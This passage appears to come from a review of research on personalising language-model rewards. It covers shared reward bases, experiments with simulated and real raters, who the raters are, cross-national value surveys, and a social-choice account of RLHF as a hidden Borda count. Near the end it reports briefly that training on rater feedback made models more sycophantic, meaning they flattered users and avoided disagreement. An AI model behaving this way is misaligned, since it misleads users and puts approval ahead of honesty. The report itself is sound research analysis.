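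Squared error is also an imperfect measure of what matters to a rater. In the table of four raters, the one-dimensional basis gave everyone the same error, yet it reversed Ben's and Cleo's preferences about jokes and kept Ada's and Dan's. Similarly, two groups could have equal regret even if one got slightly inaccurate scores and the other got the wrong favourite answer.

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't give anyone influence over decisions, since a company could still choose its default settings to please the 900. Samadi and colleagues similarly distinguish how a system represents people from what goods or opportunities they receive. Kamani and colleagues warn that fair components don't necessarily make a fair system. One could defend equal accuracy as a moral standard in its own right, but the 100 people would still need a decision rule that takes their answers into account.

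## Experiments with shared reward functions

Since 2025, several teams have tried to learn a common basis of rewards from people's choices and to use a few comparisons to place each new user in it. Their methods predict the choices of simulated users much better than a single reward does. With real people, the improvements have usually been small, and the largest disappeared when another team reran the method on much the same data.

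### Simulated users and a test on volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues needed many people to judge the same pairs of answers, which most public data sets don't offer, so they had GPT-4o simulate the users. They listed seven attributes of an answer, such as length, formality and humour, and two opposite tastes for each, such as verbose or concise. Each simulated user had tastes on two attributes, which gave 84 possible users. GPT-4o received a user's two tastes as instructions and chose between two answers to each of 100 prompts.

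From these choices the method learned eight shared dimensions. In another experiment it learned six, using the profiles in PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and about 1,500 people from 75 countries. The profiles came from real people, but GPT-4o again made the choices. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the method scored 10–15% higher than a single reward at telling preferred from rejected answers. A separate reward model for one user needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Asking 15 questions chosen to reduce uncertainty worked as well as asking more than 40 random ones.

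Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the eight dimensions on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices determined the volunteer's weights. In the other 15 pairs, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version rewritten to suit those weights. The rewritten answers had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%.

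This is encouraging because the basis came entirely from simulated users. But the personalised answers were compared with GPT-4o's default answers, not with answers fitted to a single reward, so volunteers may have preferred some rewrites because they were better for everyone, not because they were personalised. Showing volunteers rewrites that suited somebody else's weights would have separated the two explanations. Some volunteers almost always preferred the personalised answer, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that, for some users, perhaps none of the seven attributes would improve on the default.

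### Mixtures of rewards and ideal points

Bose and colleagues tested their method, LoRe, on simulated and real users. The simulated users came from PersonalLLM, a data set in which ten existing reward models score eight answers to each of about 10,000 prompts. Each simulated user's score for an answer is an average of the ten models' scores, with weights drawn at random for that user. In the most diverse setting, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so the experiment's 2,000 users had only about ten distinct tastes.

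After learning from half of these users, LoRe predicted 93.3% of the other half's choices from nine comparisons per user, while a single reward predicted 86.4%. However, LoRe assumes that each person's reward is a mixture of a few shared rewards, and PersonalLLM constructs its simulated users this way. The experiment therefore shows that LoRe can recover this structure from little data, but it can't show that real people's preferences have it.

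Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from a different picture of preference. Each person has an ideal point, and an answer is better the closer it lies to that point. Someone can then want answers of about 200 words and dislike both shorter and longer ones, whereas a simple weight on length would make longer answers always better or always worse. To save data, PAL places each person's ideal point somewhere between a few shared prototypes:

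$$a_u = w_{u1}\,p_1 + w_{u2}\,p_2 + \dots + w_{uK}\,p_K$$

Here a_u is the person's ideal point, the p's are the prototypes, and the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, as in LoRe. Another version of PAL replaces distance with a similarity measure and lets the ideal point depend on the prompt. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their own formula.

PAL's most striking result was on summaries of Reddit posts, where it predicted 91.6% of choices with two prototypes and ten comparisons from each new user. A language model trained on everyone's comparisons predicted 55.4%. But summary length determined every preference in this data set. A majority always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one, so a few answers show which group someone belongs to.

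The result was different on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's real choices between AI-generated images. There, PAL beat the best earlier model even with a single prototype, and so without any personalisation. Chen and colleagues suspect that such data sets contain little disagreement because raters follow strict rubrics and a few very active users supply much of the data. To add disagreement, they applied colour filters to the images and assigned one group a taste for red and another a taste for blue. On the altered data, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, while a single reward predicted 75.4%.

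### Results with real people

Nine or ten comparisons leave a lot of doubt about what someone wants. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that keeps track of this doubt. A small neural network turns each comparison into an estimate of the user's position and a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. The method then combines the estimates, giving more influence to the more certain ones. If one comparison gives a position of 2 with a variance of 1, and another gives 6 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 2.8 with a variance of 0.8. The user's weights depend on how close this estimate is to each of 8 or 12 shared bases, which also have positions and variances.

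The table shows how often a single reward and a shared basis correctly predicted the choices of new users. Guessing would be right half the time. Bose and colleagues selected the number of dimensions for each data set from a range of 2 to 50.

| Study and data | New users | Dimensions | Ratings per new user | Single reward | Shared basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated | 2–50 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
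| Lee and colleagues, PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated | 8 | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Simulated, by length | 2 | 10 | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| Bose and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 20 real | 2–50 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Lee and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 20 real | 8 | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | 643 real | 2–50 | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, PRISM | 623 real | 12 | About 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% |

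Apart from one result, the gains for real people are between 1 and 3 percentage points. Some of the benefit may also shrink with more data. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead over the single reward for new annotators was 6.2 points when Bose and colleagues trained on 100 comparisons per known annotator, but 2.4 points when they trained on 150. LoRe did about equally well both times, while the single reward improved.

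The exception is LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM, which is surprisingly large for about four comparisons per person. When Lee and colleagues reran LoRe on PRISM, it scored 59.7% for new users, compared with 60.2% for a single reward and 60.8% for PAL. Among other differences between the two LoRe experiments, Bose and colleagues used the fixed features of a large model already trained to score answers, while Lee and colleagues retrained a small general language model. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Lee and colleagues' own method improved by less than one point with a model 13 times as large. The ten-point gain is weak evidence until someone reproduces it.

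The method of Shenfeld and colleagues did even worse in the rerun. On the most diverse PersonalLLM data, it predicted 94.4% of known users' choices but only 81.1% of new users' choices, compared with 90.5% for the single reward. Personal weights based on nine comparisons can therefore make predictions worse. However, the test may have been unfair, because the method normally selects its own questions and the data set supplied fixed ones.

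The method of Lee and colleagues also produced more realistic probabilities, an improvement that accuracy doesn't measure and that could matter more in use. On PRISM, the single reward picked the right answer 60% of the time but gave its picks probabilities that were far too high. The error in its probabilities was 0.686, hardly better than the 0.693 from assigning 50% to every answer. Lee and colleagues' method reduced this error to 0.635. A chatbot with more realistic probabilities could ask the user a question when it is unsure instead of relying on a bad guess.

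### Axes that describe choices

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, build a basis without using data on who made each choice. They pool 550,000 comparisons, some from human raters and some from GPT models. A language model represents each answer as a list of at least 2,048 numbers. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected answer's numbers from the chosen answer's. They then apply PCA to the differences and use each resulting axis as a reward.

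The rows of this table are choices, while the rows of the table with Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan were people. The axes therefore show how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, which need not be how people differ. The axes depend mostly on which answers were paired, and the votes hardly affect them. If a rater had chosen the other answer, the difference z would become −z, but PCA works with products of the entries in z, and these stay the same because the minus signs cancel. The votes matter only through the average difference, which PCA subtracts at the start.

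The first axis does not necessarily represent the taste of the majority, although Luo and colleagues found that it had the highest overall accuracy of the 100 largest axes on both of their test benchmarks. With their smaller model it scored 73.5% on one benchmark, about the same as an ordinary single reward (73.3%). But the benchmarks measure agreement with answer keys for categories such as safety, reasoning and humour, which is different from agreement with most people. The underlying model was also already a reward model, so its strongest axis may reflect the general notion of quality from its earlier training.

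Other axes did much better in particular categories. One scored 96.4% on humour, compared with 69.0% for the single reward. Luo and colleagues then treated each of five categories as a new user and set the weights on 100 axes from five examples per category. Average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. However, 100 random directions gave more than two thirds of that improvement, reaching 84.8%. With a larger model, the PCA axes had a clearer advantage. They scored 93.1%, compared with 84.4% for the single reward and 82.3% and 87.5% for two kinds of random directions.

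A benchmark category is also much simpler than a real user, because everything in the humour category rewards humour. The axes may be a useful starting point for personalisation, but the experiment doesn't show how well they would represent a person's preferences.

### A taste outside the basis

Suppose φ measures only brevity. A new user likes short answers, but cares twice as much about whether an answer contains examples. The user chooses answer A over answer B with probability

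$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(b+2e))}$$

where b is 1 if A is the shorter answer and −1 if B is, and e is 1 if A has the examples and −1 if B has them.

Suppose also that the shorter answer has the examples in half of the pairs. The user then chooses the shorter answer 95% of the time when it has the examples and 27% of the time when it doesn't, or 61% on average. A system that models only brevity can reproduce this average with a weight of 0.45, although the user's real weight on brevity is 1. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.65 after 10 ratings, 0.21 after 100, and 0.06 after 1,000. Even with the more precise estimate, the system predicts the shorter answer every time and is right only 61% of the time. With examples in the basis, it could be right 84% of the time.

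The result can be worse, because examples usually make an answer longer. If the longer answer has the examples in 80% of the pairs, the user chooses the shorter answer only 41% of the time, and the estimated weight on brevity converges to −0.38. The system will then write long answers, with or without examples, for someone who likes short ones. More ratings of the same kind reduce the uncertainty in the estimate without correcting its sign.

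Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this. In the method of Lee and colleagues, every additional comparison reduces the variance of the combined estimate, even if it contradicts the earlier ones. In the numerical example above, the combined variance would be 0.8 whether the second comparison suggested a position of 6 or 60. The variance reflects how much information the comparisons provide about a person's position in the basis, but not whether the person fits the basis.

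Choosing better questions doesn't solve the problem either. Shenfeld and colleagues select the pair of answers that would reveal most about the weights, so the two answers differ in what φ already measures and differ in examples only by accident.

Chen and colleagues prove a result that shows the same limit in general form. For a simple version of PAL, the extra error for new users is at most on the order of

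$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

Here D is the length of the list of numbers that represents an answer, K is the number of prototypes, N is the number of people in the training data, and m is the number of ratings from the new user. The left-hand term is the error from learning the basis from a limited number of people, and the right-hand term is the error from locating the new user in it. Both shrink as the data grow. But the formula bounds only the error beyond that of the best possible basis with K prototypes. The error that basis makes in representing a person remains however large m becomes.

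Methods that use mixtures can also represent only preferences that lie between their prototypes. If PAL's prototypes represented preferences for 50-word and 200-word answers, no mixture could represent someone who wants 400 words, even though length is in the basis. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to people outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest that future systems keep learning new ones. Shenfeld and colleagues' method allows any weights, so it can represent extreme tastes as long as φ contains the right dimension.

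### Users whom few others agree with

Average accuracy can hide poor results for people with rare tastes. Zhao, Ni and colleagues measured this in *PAFO* (June 2026). They define a user's support rate as the share of other users who would make the same choice, averaged over the user's choices. If 90%, 60% and 30% of the others agree with a user's three choices, the support rate is 60%. The definition doesn't depend on age, nationality or any other group membership, so it can identify people whom a demographic comparison would miss.

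All the users in the study were simulated. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues created 100 users from PersonalLLM and defined the minority as the 15% with the lowest support rates. In the other, they created 500 users, each with a fixed favourite among five styles of answer. Of these users, 60% preferred an academic style and 25% a business style. Three minorities, each making up 5% of the users, preferred an entertaining style, a literary style and an ordinary answer respectively.

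The table gives the accuracy for each group. Variational preference learning, group preference optimisation and personalised RLHF adapt a reward model to the user.

| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | Five styles, minority | Five styles, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
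| Group preference optimisation | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Personalised RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised RLHF, more weight on the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

In the experiment with five styles, the single reward picked the wrong answer for minority users about seven times in ten, worse than the 50% expected from guessing, because it had learned the majority's taste and applied it to everyone. Two of the three personalised methods were hardly better for the minority in that experiment, and on PersonalLLM they were worse than the single reward for the minority. The ability to represent different tastes is of little use if the training data do too little to make the method learn the rare ones.

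Personalised RLHF did much better. It learns a code for each user along with the reward model. PAFO builds on this method. Zhao and colleagues first train the personalised model on everyone's data, then train a separate copy further on each minority's data. For every comparison in the training data, the model for that user's group provides a target for how far the preferred answer's score should be above the other's. A single model then learns to match both these targets and the original choices. PAFO needs the group labels only during training, so the finished system doesn't need information about who belongs to a minority.

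PAFO was more accurate than personalised RLHF for the minority and no less accurate for the majority. Its lead over simply giving the minority more weight is less certain. On PersonalLLM, the minority's test consisted of 15 users with 20 comparisons each, so PAFO's lead of 75.0% to 73.3% is five comparisons out of 300. PAFO also achieved only part of the possible gain for this minority. A model specialised in the group reached 86.7% for it, although that model's accuracy for the majority fell to 74.5%.

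The study doesn't cover PAL or the linear methods of Shenfeld and colleagues and Bose and colleagues, so how accurate those methods are for rare users is still unknown. It tests new comparisons from users who were in the training data, and a newcomer with a rare taste would probably be harder to serve. Zhao and colleagues can calculate what every simulated user would choose for every pair, but real raters have seldom judged the same answers, so even finding the minority among them would be difficult.

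### What simulated users can show

Researchers know exactly what simulated users want, so they can check whether a method recovers the right tastes, how many questions it needs and which users it serves badly. PAFO's comparison of rare and common tastes would be very hard to run on existing data from real people. If a method fails on users this simple and consistent, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on real people.

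Success is much less informative, because the researchers decide in advance how many tastes there are. When Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe the dimensions their method had found, the descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and conciseness versus elaborateness. These are two of the seven attributes they had used to build the users. This result confirms that the method works, but it would be circular to cite it as evidence that human preferences have about seven dimensions.

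New simulated users also rarely have tastes that are missing from the training data. Each of the 14 tastes in that experiment belongs to 12 of the 84 users, so the random fifth of users held back for testing will almost certainly share their tastes with users in the training set, only in new combinations. The new PersonalLLM users are likewise mixtures of the same ten reward models. These tests measure how quickly a method can place someone in a basis that fits, but they don't show what happens to someone it doesn't fit.

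Researchers could test this by leaving out a taste. For example, they could remove every user who cares about humour, learn the basis from the rest, and see how the system treats people who love or hate jokes. This would better imitate a new user with an unexpected taste, though researchers can leave out only tastes they have thought of.

Using profiles of real people makes the simulation more varied but doesn't remove the problem. The language model receives the same instructions for any two people with the same profile, so differences between them that the profile omits are lost. Bose and colleagues also warn that language models acting as judges tend to favour dominant preferences and undervalue minority ones. A simulated population may therefore be more uniform than the people it imitates.

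The small gains with real people are also hard to interpret because they could mean that people differ less than the simulations assume, that the bases omit what people disagree about, or that people choose inconsistently. Suppose someone picks the answer they like better 80% of the time and picks the other by mistake 20% of the time. They will give the same answer to a repeated question only 68% of the time, and even a perfect model of their taste will predict only 80% of their choices. Repeating questions would show how much of the remaining error a better basis could remove.

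## Surveys of raters and of values

Surveys that record who gave each rating show whose preferences the data contain. They also help explain why shared bases have improved predictions so little for real people.

### The first raters

Between 2020 and 2022, the leading companies described their raters in some detail. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired and trained its own raters, who came from a range of backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. For InstructGPT, it hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024). Google's paper on another early chatbot, *LaMDA* (2022), acknowledges that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented among the raters and that the raters might not reflect the system's users.

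Anthropic gave its most important rating tasks to about 30 people. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly half came from Upwork and half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The fifteen or so Mechanical Turk workers, all based in the United States, usually made 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a given week, partly because they were paid per task, which rewarded speed.

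A small pool of raters will often miss rare preferences. If one person in 100 has a certain preference, a random sample of 30 people has a 74% chance of including nobody who has it.

Outsiders know less about the raters of current models. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, write that companies disclose little about how they align their models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgments come from very small pools of raters, sometimes inside the company itself. ChatGPT's users can also rate its answers, and by January 2024 they could do so in 193 countries, but those who do may differ from the rest.

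### PRISM

To survey a wider public for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Samples of 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 national studies so that no region would dominate. The sample still leans towards White, Western and educated people. Pay may also affect who takes part. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states.

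Participants first rated how important various qualities of an answer were to them. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The best-rated model then continued the conversation and offered two answers at each turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings. The researchers gave no guidelines on what counts as a good answer, so the ratings reflect the participants' own standards.

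Nearly everyone wanted factual, helpful and well-written answers, with average importance scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Participants agreed less about how important it was for an answer to reflect their own values, and the average score was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. People still differed when they had asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists.

No model satisfied most people. The best choice for the American sample had a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among four models, compared with 25% for a model picked at random. Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody, and larger groups tended to choose better. Americans as a whole were less satisfied when only men chose than when a representative group of the same size did. When only White people chose, average satisfaction in the whole population seemed to rise, but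 non-White people were less satisfied.

The regional results need more caution. One model rose seven places when the ranking included only participants in Africa, and another fell seven places when it included only those in Asia. But even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings of the leading models, so chance may explain part of these shifts.

### Answers that are too similar

Raters can reveal only those differences that the answers let them express. In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested whether PRISM's answers varied enough to show raters' differences. They used four broad values with which political scientists compare countries. Traditional values emphasise religion, family and authority, and secular-rational values emphasise these less. Survival values put economic and physical security first,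 while self-expression values favour tolerance and participation.

GPT-4o replaced the raters and always chose the answer closer to one of these values. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the choices and had GPT-4o judge whether its new answers were closer to that value than the original model's. They compared PRISM's own answers with sets of four answers that a single model wrote together when instructed to represent diverse values. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers closer to the value after direct preference optimisation. A result of 50% means the model learned nothing about the value.

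| Value to learn | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Deliberately diverse answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 61.6% | 80.8% |

The results with PRISM's answers were poor because the answers were too similar. Inconsistent raters can't be the cause, since GPT-4o applied the same standard throughout. The similarity is probably part of the reason that gains on PRISM were small in the experiments with shared rewards, although it can't account for the differences in taste that PRISM's answers do reveal, such as preferences about length.

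Zhang and colleagues used diverse answers to build the Community Alignment data set. In two rounds in 2025, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts. The researchers removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks.

Recruiting a balanced sample was difficult, even with hourly pay of $28 to $90. In India, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35. All raters needed some English to follow the instructions, and many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers therefore also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it on education. Meta's account is far more detailed than the early descriptions of raters, but it covers a public research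 data set, not the people who rate answers for Meta's products.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a later data set with more people but fewer comparisons. Prolific recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant talked to two models at once and compared them overall and on four dimensions derived from a factor analysis in a pilot study.

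| | PRISM | Community Alignment | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | 23,404 |
| Origin | Born in 75 countries | Five countries | US and UK |
| Judgments | 68,371 ratings | 233,319 comparisons | 119,890 judgments on five scales |
| Typical amount per person | 6 conversations | 26 conversations | About 1 comparison |
| Source of the answers | 21 models | 1 model, mostly told to vary values | 28 models |

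HUMAINE has the most participants but is the least useful for learning what an individual wants. It has about one comparison per person, so researchers can't separate someone's lasting taste from a passing reaction.

### Groups and individuals

It is tempting to use age or nationality as a shortcut to a person's preferences. How well this works depends on how the total variation divides:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance of the group averages} + \text{average variance within groups}$$

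Suppose younger people give a playful answer an average of 6 out of 10 and older people give it 5. The groups are equally large, and the ratings in each have a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the averages is 0.25 and the variance within each group is 4, so age explains only 6% of the total variance. If each group's ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen younger person likes the answer more than a randomly chosen older person just 64% of the time.

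In HUMAINE, model rankings varied more with age than with ethnicity or politics. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. One model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those over 54. But many of the lower-ranked models had almost equal scores, so a small difference in taste could move them several places. These figures also don't measure how much people of the same age disagree.

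In other kinds of ratings, demographics can leave much of the disagreement unexplained. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a set of safety ratings with 123 judgments per item. Agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, yet demographics predicted the ratings weakly. In a set of toxicity ratings, agreement was similar (0.27), but demographics, especially age, were better predictors. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, finds that group identity matters mainly in socially charged tasks and warns against inferring an individual's judgment from their group.

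The most direct evidence on chatbot answers comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which used the PRISM data to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher. A formula with the same weights for everyone was right 65.8% of the time. Adding demographics and experience with chatbots lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, probably because the formula then fitted chance patterns that did not hold for new people.

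Participants rewarded longer answers on average, but they differed in how much. The average weight on length was 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. These people are hard to identify. When the researchers estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with about six conversations per person, even if the differences are real. The best personal information improved predictions by only 0.13 points, while a better formula for everyone improved them by 1.11.

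*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested personalisation with 530 of the original participants, who returned after two years and compared four models without knowing which was which. One, the pooled model, had learned from everybody's PRISM ratings. Another, the personalised model, had also learned a personal code for each participant, a weighted combination of shared components that form a kind of common basis. Participants preferred the personalised model's first answer in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%, where chance would give 25%. The difference between the two was borderline statistically significant.

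The participants were also inconsistent. After each set of conversations, they rated and ranked the four models, but the highest-rated model ranked first only 68.8% of the time. The small gains from shared bases may therefore come from inconsistent choices, missing dimensions or similar tastes, but the evidence for similar tastes is the weakest. People differ in stable ways that a few conversations can't measure well.

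### A map of the world's values

The values in Meta's experiment come from the best-known common basis of values. The World Values Survey has interviewed people in about a hundred countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its results to place countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

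The map is based on ten questions, five for each axis. The first five cover the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence and determination. The others cover homosexuality, happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, and whether security matters more than having a say. Inglehart and Welzel averaged the answers in each country, ran a factor analysis on the averages, kept two factors and rotated them. A country's scores on these factors are its coordinates on the map. Russia, for example, combines secular values with survival values. The United States leans toward self-expression but has more traditional values than most rich countries.

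The two dimensions explain more than 70% of the variation between countries in answers to the ten questions, but much less of the variation between individuals. Other questions could add other dimensions, so the 70% figure doesn't apply to all differences in values.

Averaging can produce such a gap by itself. Suppose a person's answer to each of two questions is the sum of a national component and a personal one. The national component has a variance of 1 and is the same for both questions, while the personal component has a variance of 4 and is uncorrelated between them. Among individuals, the two answers have a correlation of 0.2, and the first principal component explains 60% of the variance. In averages of 1,000 people per country, the personal components almost cancel out, and the first component explains 99.8%. Country still explains only 20% of the variation in individuals' answers.

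Inglehart and Welzel attribute much of the pattern's weakness among individuals to random errors in survey answers, which average out in national figures. But real personal differences also average out, so the high figure for countries can't show how much of the individual variation was error.

Critics also doubt that the dimensions mean the same thing everywhere, the problem of measurement invariance that arose with personality questionnaires. In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods found little evidence that the survey's value dimensions are comparable outside a small number of rich democracies. Welzel and Inglehart replied that an index of national culture can combine attitudes that don't go together within every country. They judge the index by whether national scores relate to things like democracy as the theory predicts.

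In 2021, Welzel and colleagues added that correlations shrink where nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 95% of people in a country call God very important, that question can hardly correlate with anything there. Bart Meuleman and colleagues objected that good predictions don't prove that scores are comparable. For example, if people in rich countries interpret a question differently, the resulting bias will also correlate with everything that wealth brings. Welzel and Inglehart's reply reasonably defends using the map to compare countries, but it gives little support to using it to place individuals.

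The dimensions separate countries on questions about God and abortion, but Zhang and colleagues found that they did not separate the five countries on everyday chatbot requests, which is a further reason for caution. The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,000 people in each country, in samples that matched the population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests, such as one for a funny wedding toast, and chose among four answers. One was an ordinary answer from a Llama model, and the other three represented two opposite values and a balance between them. People within each country differed widely in their choices, but the distribution of choices was similar across countries.

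### Models compared with surveys

In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues gave nine language models about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls. The gap between the models' answers and the public's was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when the researchers asked the models to answer as members of particular groups. A weakness of such tests is that the opinions a model picks from a list often don't match what it writes when it answers freely.

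Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models the same everyday requests as the people in the YouGov survey and had GPT-4o score the answers. In English, almost all the models' scores showed secular-rational and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of people's scores. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

The 41% probably exaggerates the mismatch. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. Including these choices moves people's scores towards self-expression, although many people in every country remain on the survival side. Leaving them out also makes the scores less precise. About 70% of the requests concerned the two dimensions, so an American would have had roughly seven choices on each, of which about three remained. Three random choices would give scores with a standard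 deviation of 0.24 on the scale from 0 to 1. Part of the spread among people is therefore due to chance, whereas each model's score is an average over all the requests.

Survey data can also move a model towards a country's values. *PLURAL* (2026) describes about 500,000 artificial comparisons generated from the Integrated Values Survey to represent people in 20 countries. Training on them reduced the gap between a model's answers and a country's cultural profile by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values, although an answer can represent a nation well and still suit few of its citizens.

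Predicting an individual's preferences is harder than predicting a group's. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o simulated each participant using their demographics and their own description of their values. Its overall ranking of the four models closely matched the human one. But even with the participant's conversations, it identified their favourite model only 40.1% of the time, well below the 68.8% at which people agreed with themselves.

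### What the questions leave out

Survey answers depend heavily on what researchers ask. When PRISM's participants rated items on a list, they gave factual answers one of the highest importance scores. But when they described in their own words how an AI should behave, only 49% asked for truthfulness, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the descriptions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale consider these descriptions "top of mind" preferences, so the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

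The descriptions also revealed disagreements that a rating scale hides. Some people who wanted truthfulness meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinions, and some wanted unpopular views. Others distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. All these people would have similar weights on a dimension called "truthfulness", although they might choose different answers.

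The list omitted some important preferences. PRISM's survey never asked about length, but length was more strongly associated with the ratings than any other feature that Chen, Zheng and Zhu measured. Participants' general priorities did not predict how much they rewarded length, but participants whose comments in earlier conversations asked for shorter answers rewarded it less in later ones. Asking about concrete features may therefore be more useful than asking about broad values.

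Surveys provide even less evidence of what people would want after reflection. When the participants in *PRISM-X* reread their descriptions from two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. The descriptions were probably not passing whims, then, but people can hold a preference for years without examining it. The same people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic answers, which flattered them or avoided disagreement, and training on PRISM's ratings made the models more sycophantic. Some participants might object if they knew they were rewarding sycophancy. To find out, researchers would have to explain the effect, give people time to discuss it and then ask them again.

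## Theorems on combining raters into one reward

A company that knew every rater's preferences exactly would still have to resolve their disagreements before it could train one chatbot for everyone. Social choice theory studies mathematically how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Since 2023, theorists have used it to work out which voting rule a single reward follows and how much the public can lose as a result.

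### A hidden Borda count

Suppose that 55 of 100 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B wins under a Borda count, which gives an answer two points for each rater who ranks it first and one point for each who ranks it second. B gets 145 points, A gets 110 and C gets 45.

A Bradley–Terry reward fitted to these raters' choices also puts B first. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell pointed this out for RLHF, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper on tournament results. The proof is short. At the best fit, every answer y satisfies

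$$\text{average over rivals } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(y)-r(z)))} = \text{share of comparisons that } y \text{ wins}$$

The right side is the Borda score on a different scale. The left side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward. For the 100 raters, the best fit gives these predictions:

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
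| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and 100% of those with C, an average of 72.5%. The model predicts 63% and 82%, which have the same average, but it wrongly predicts that B wins most of its comparisons with A.

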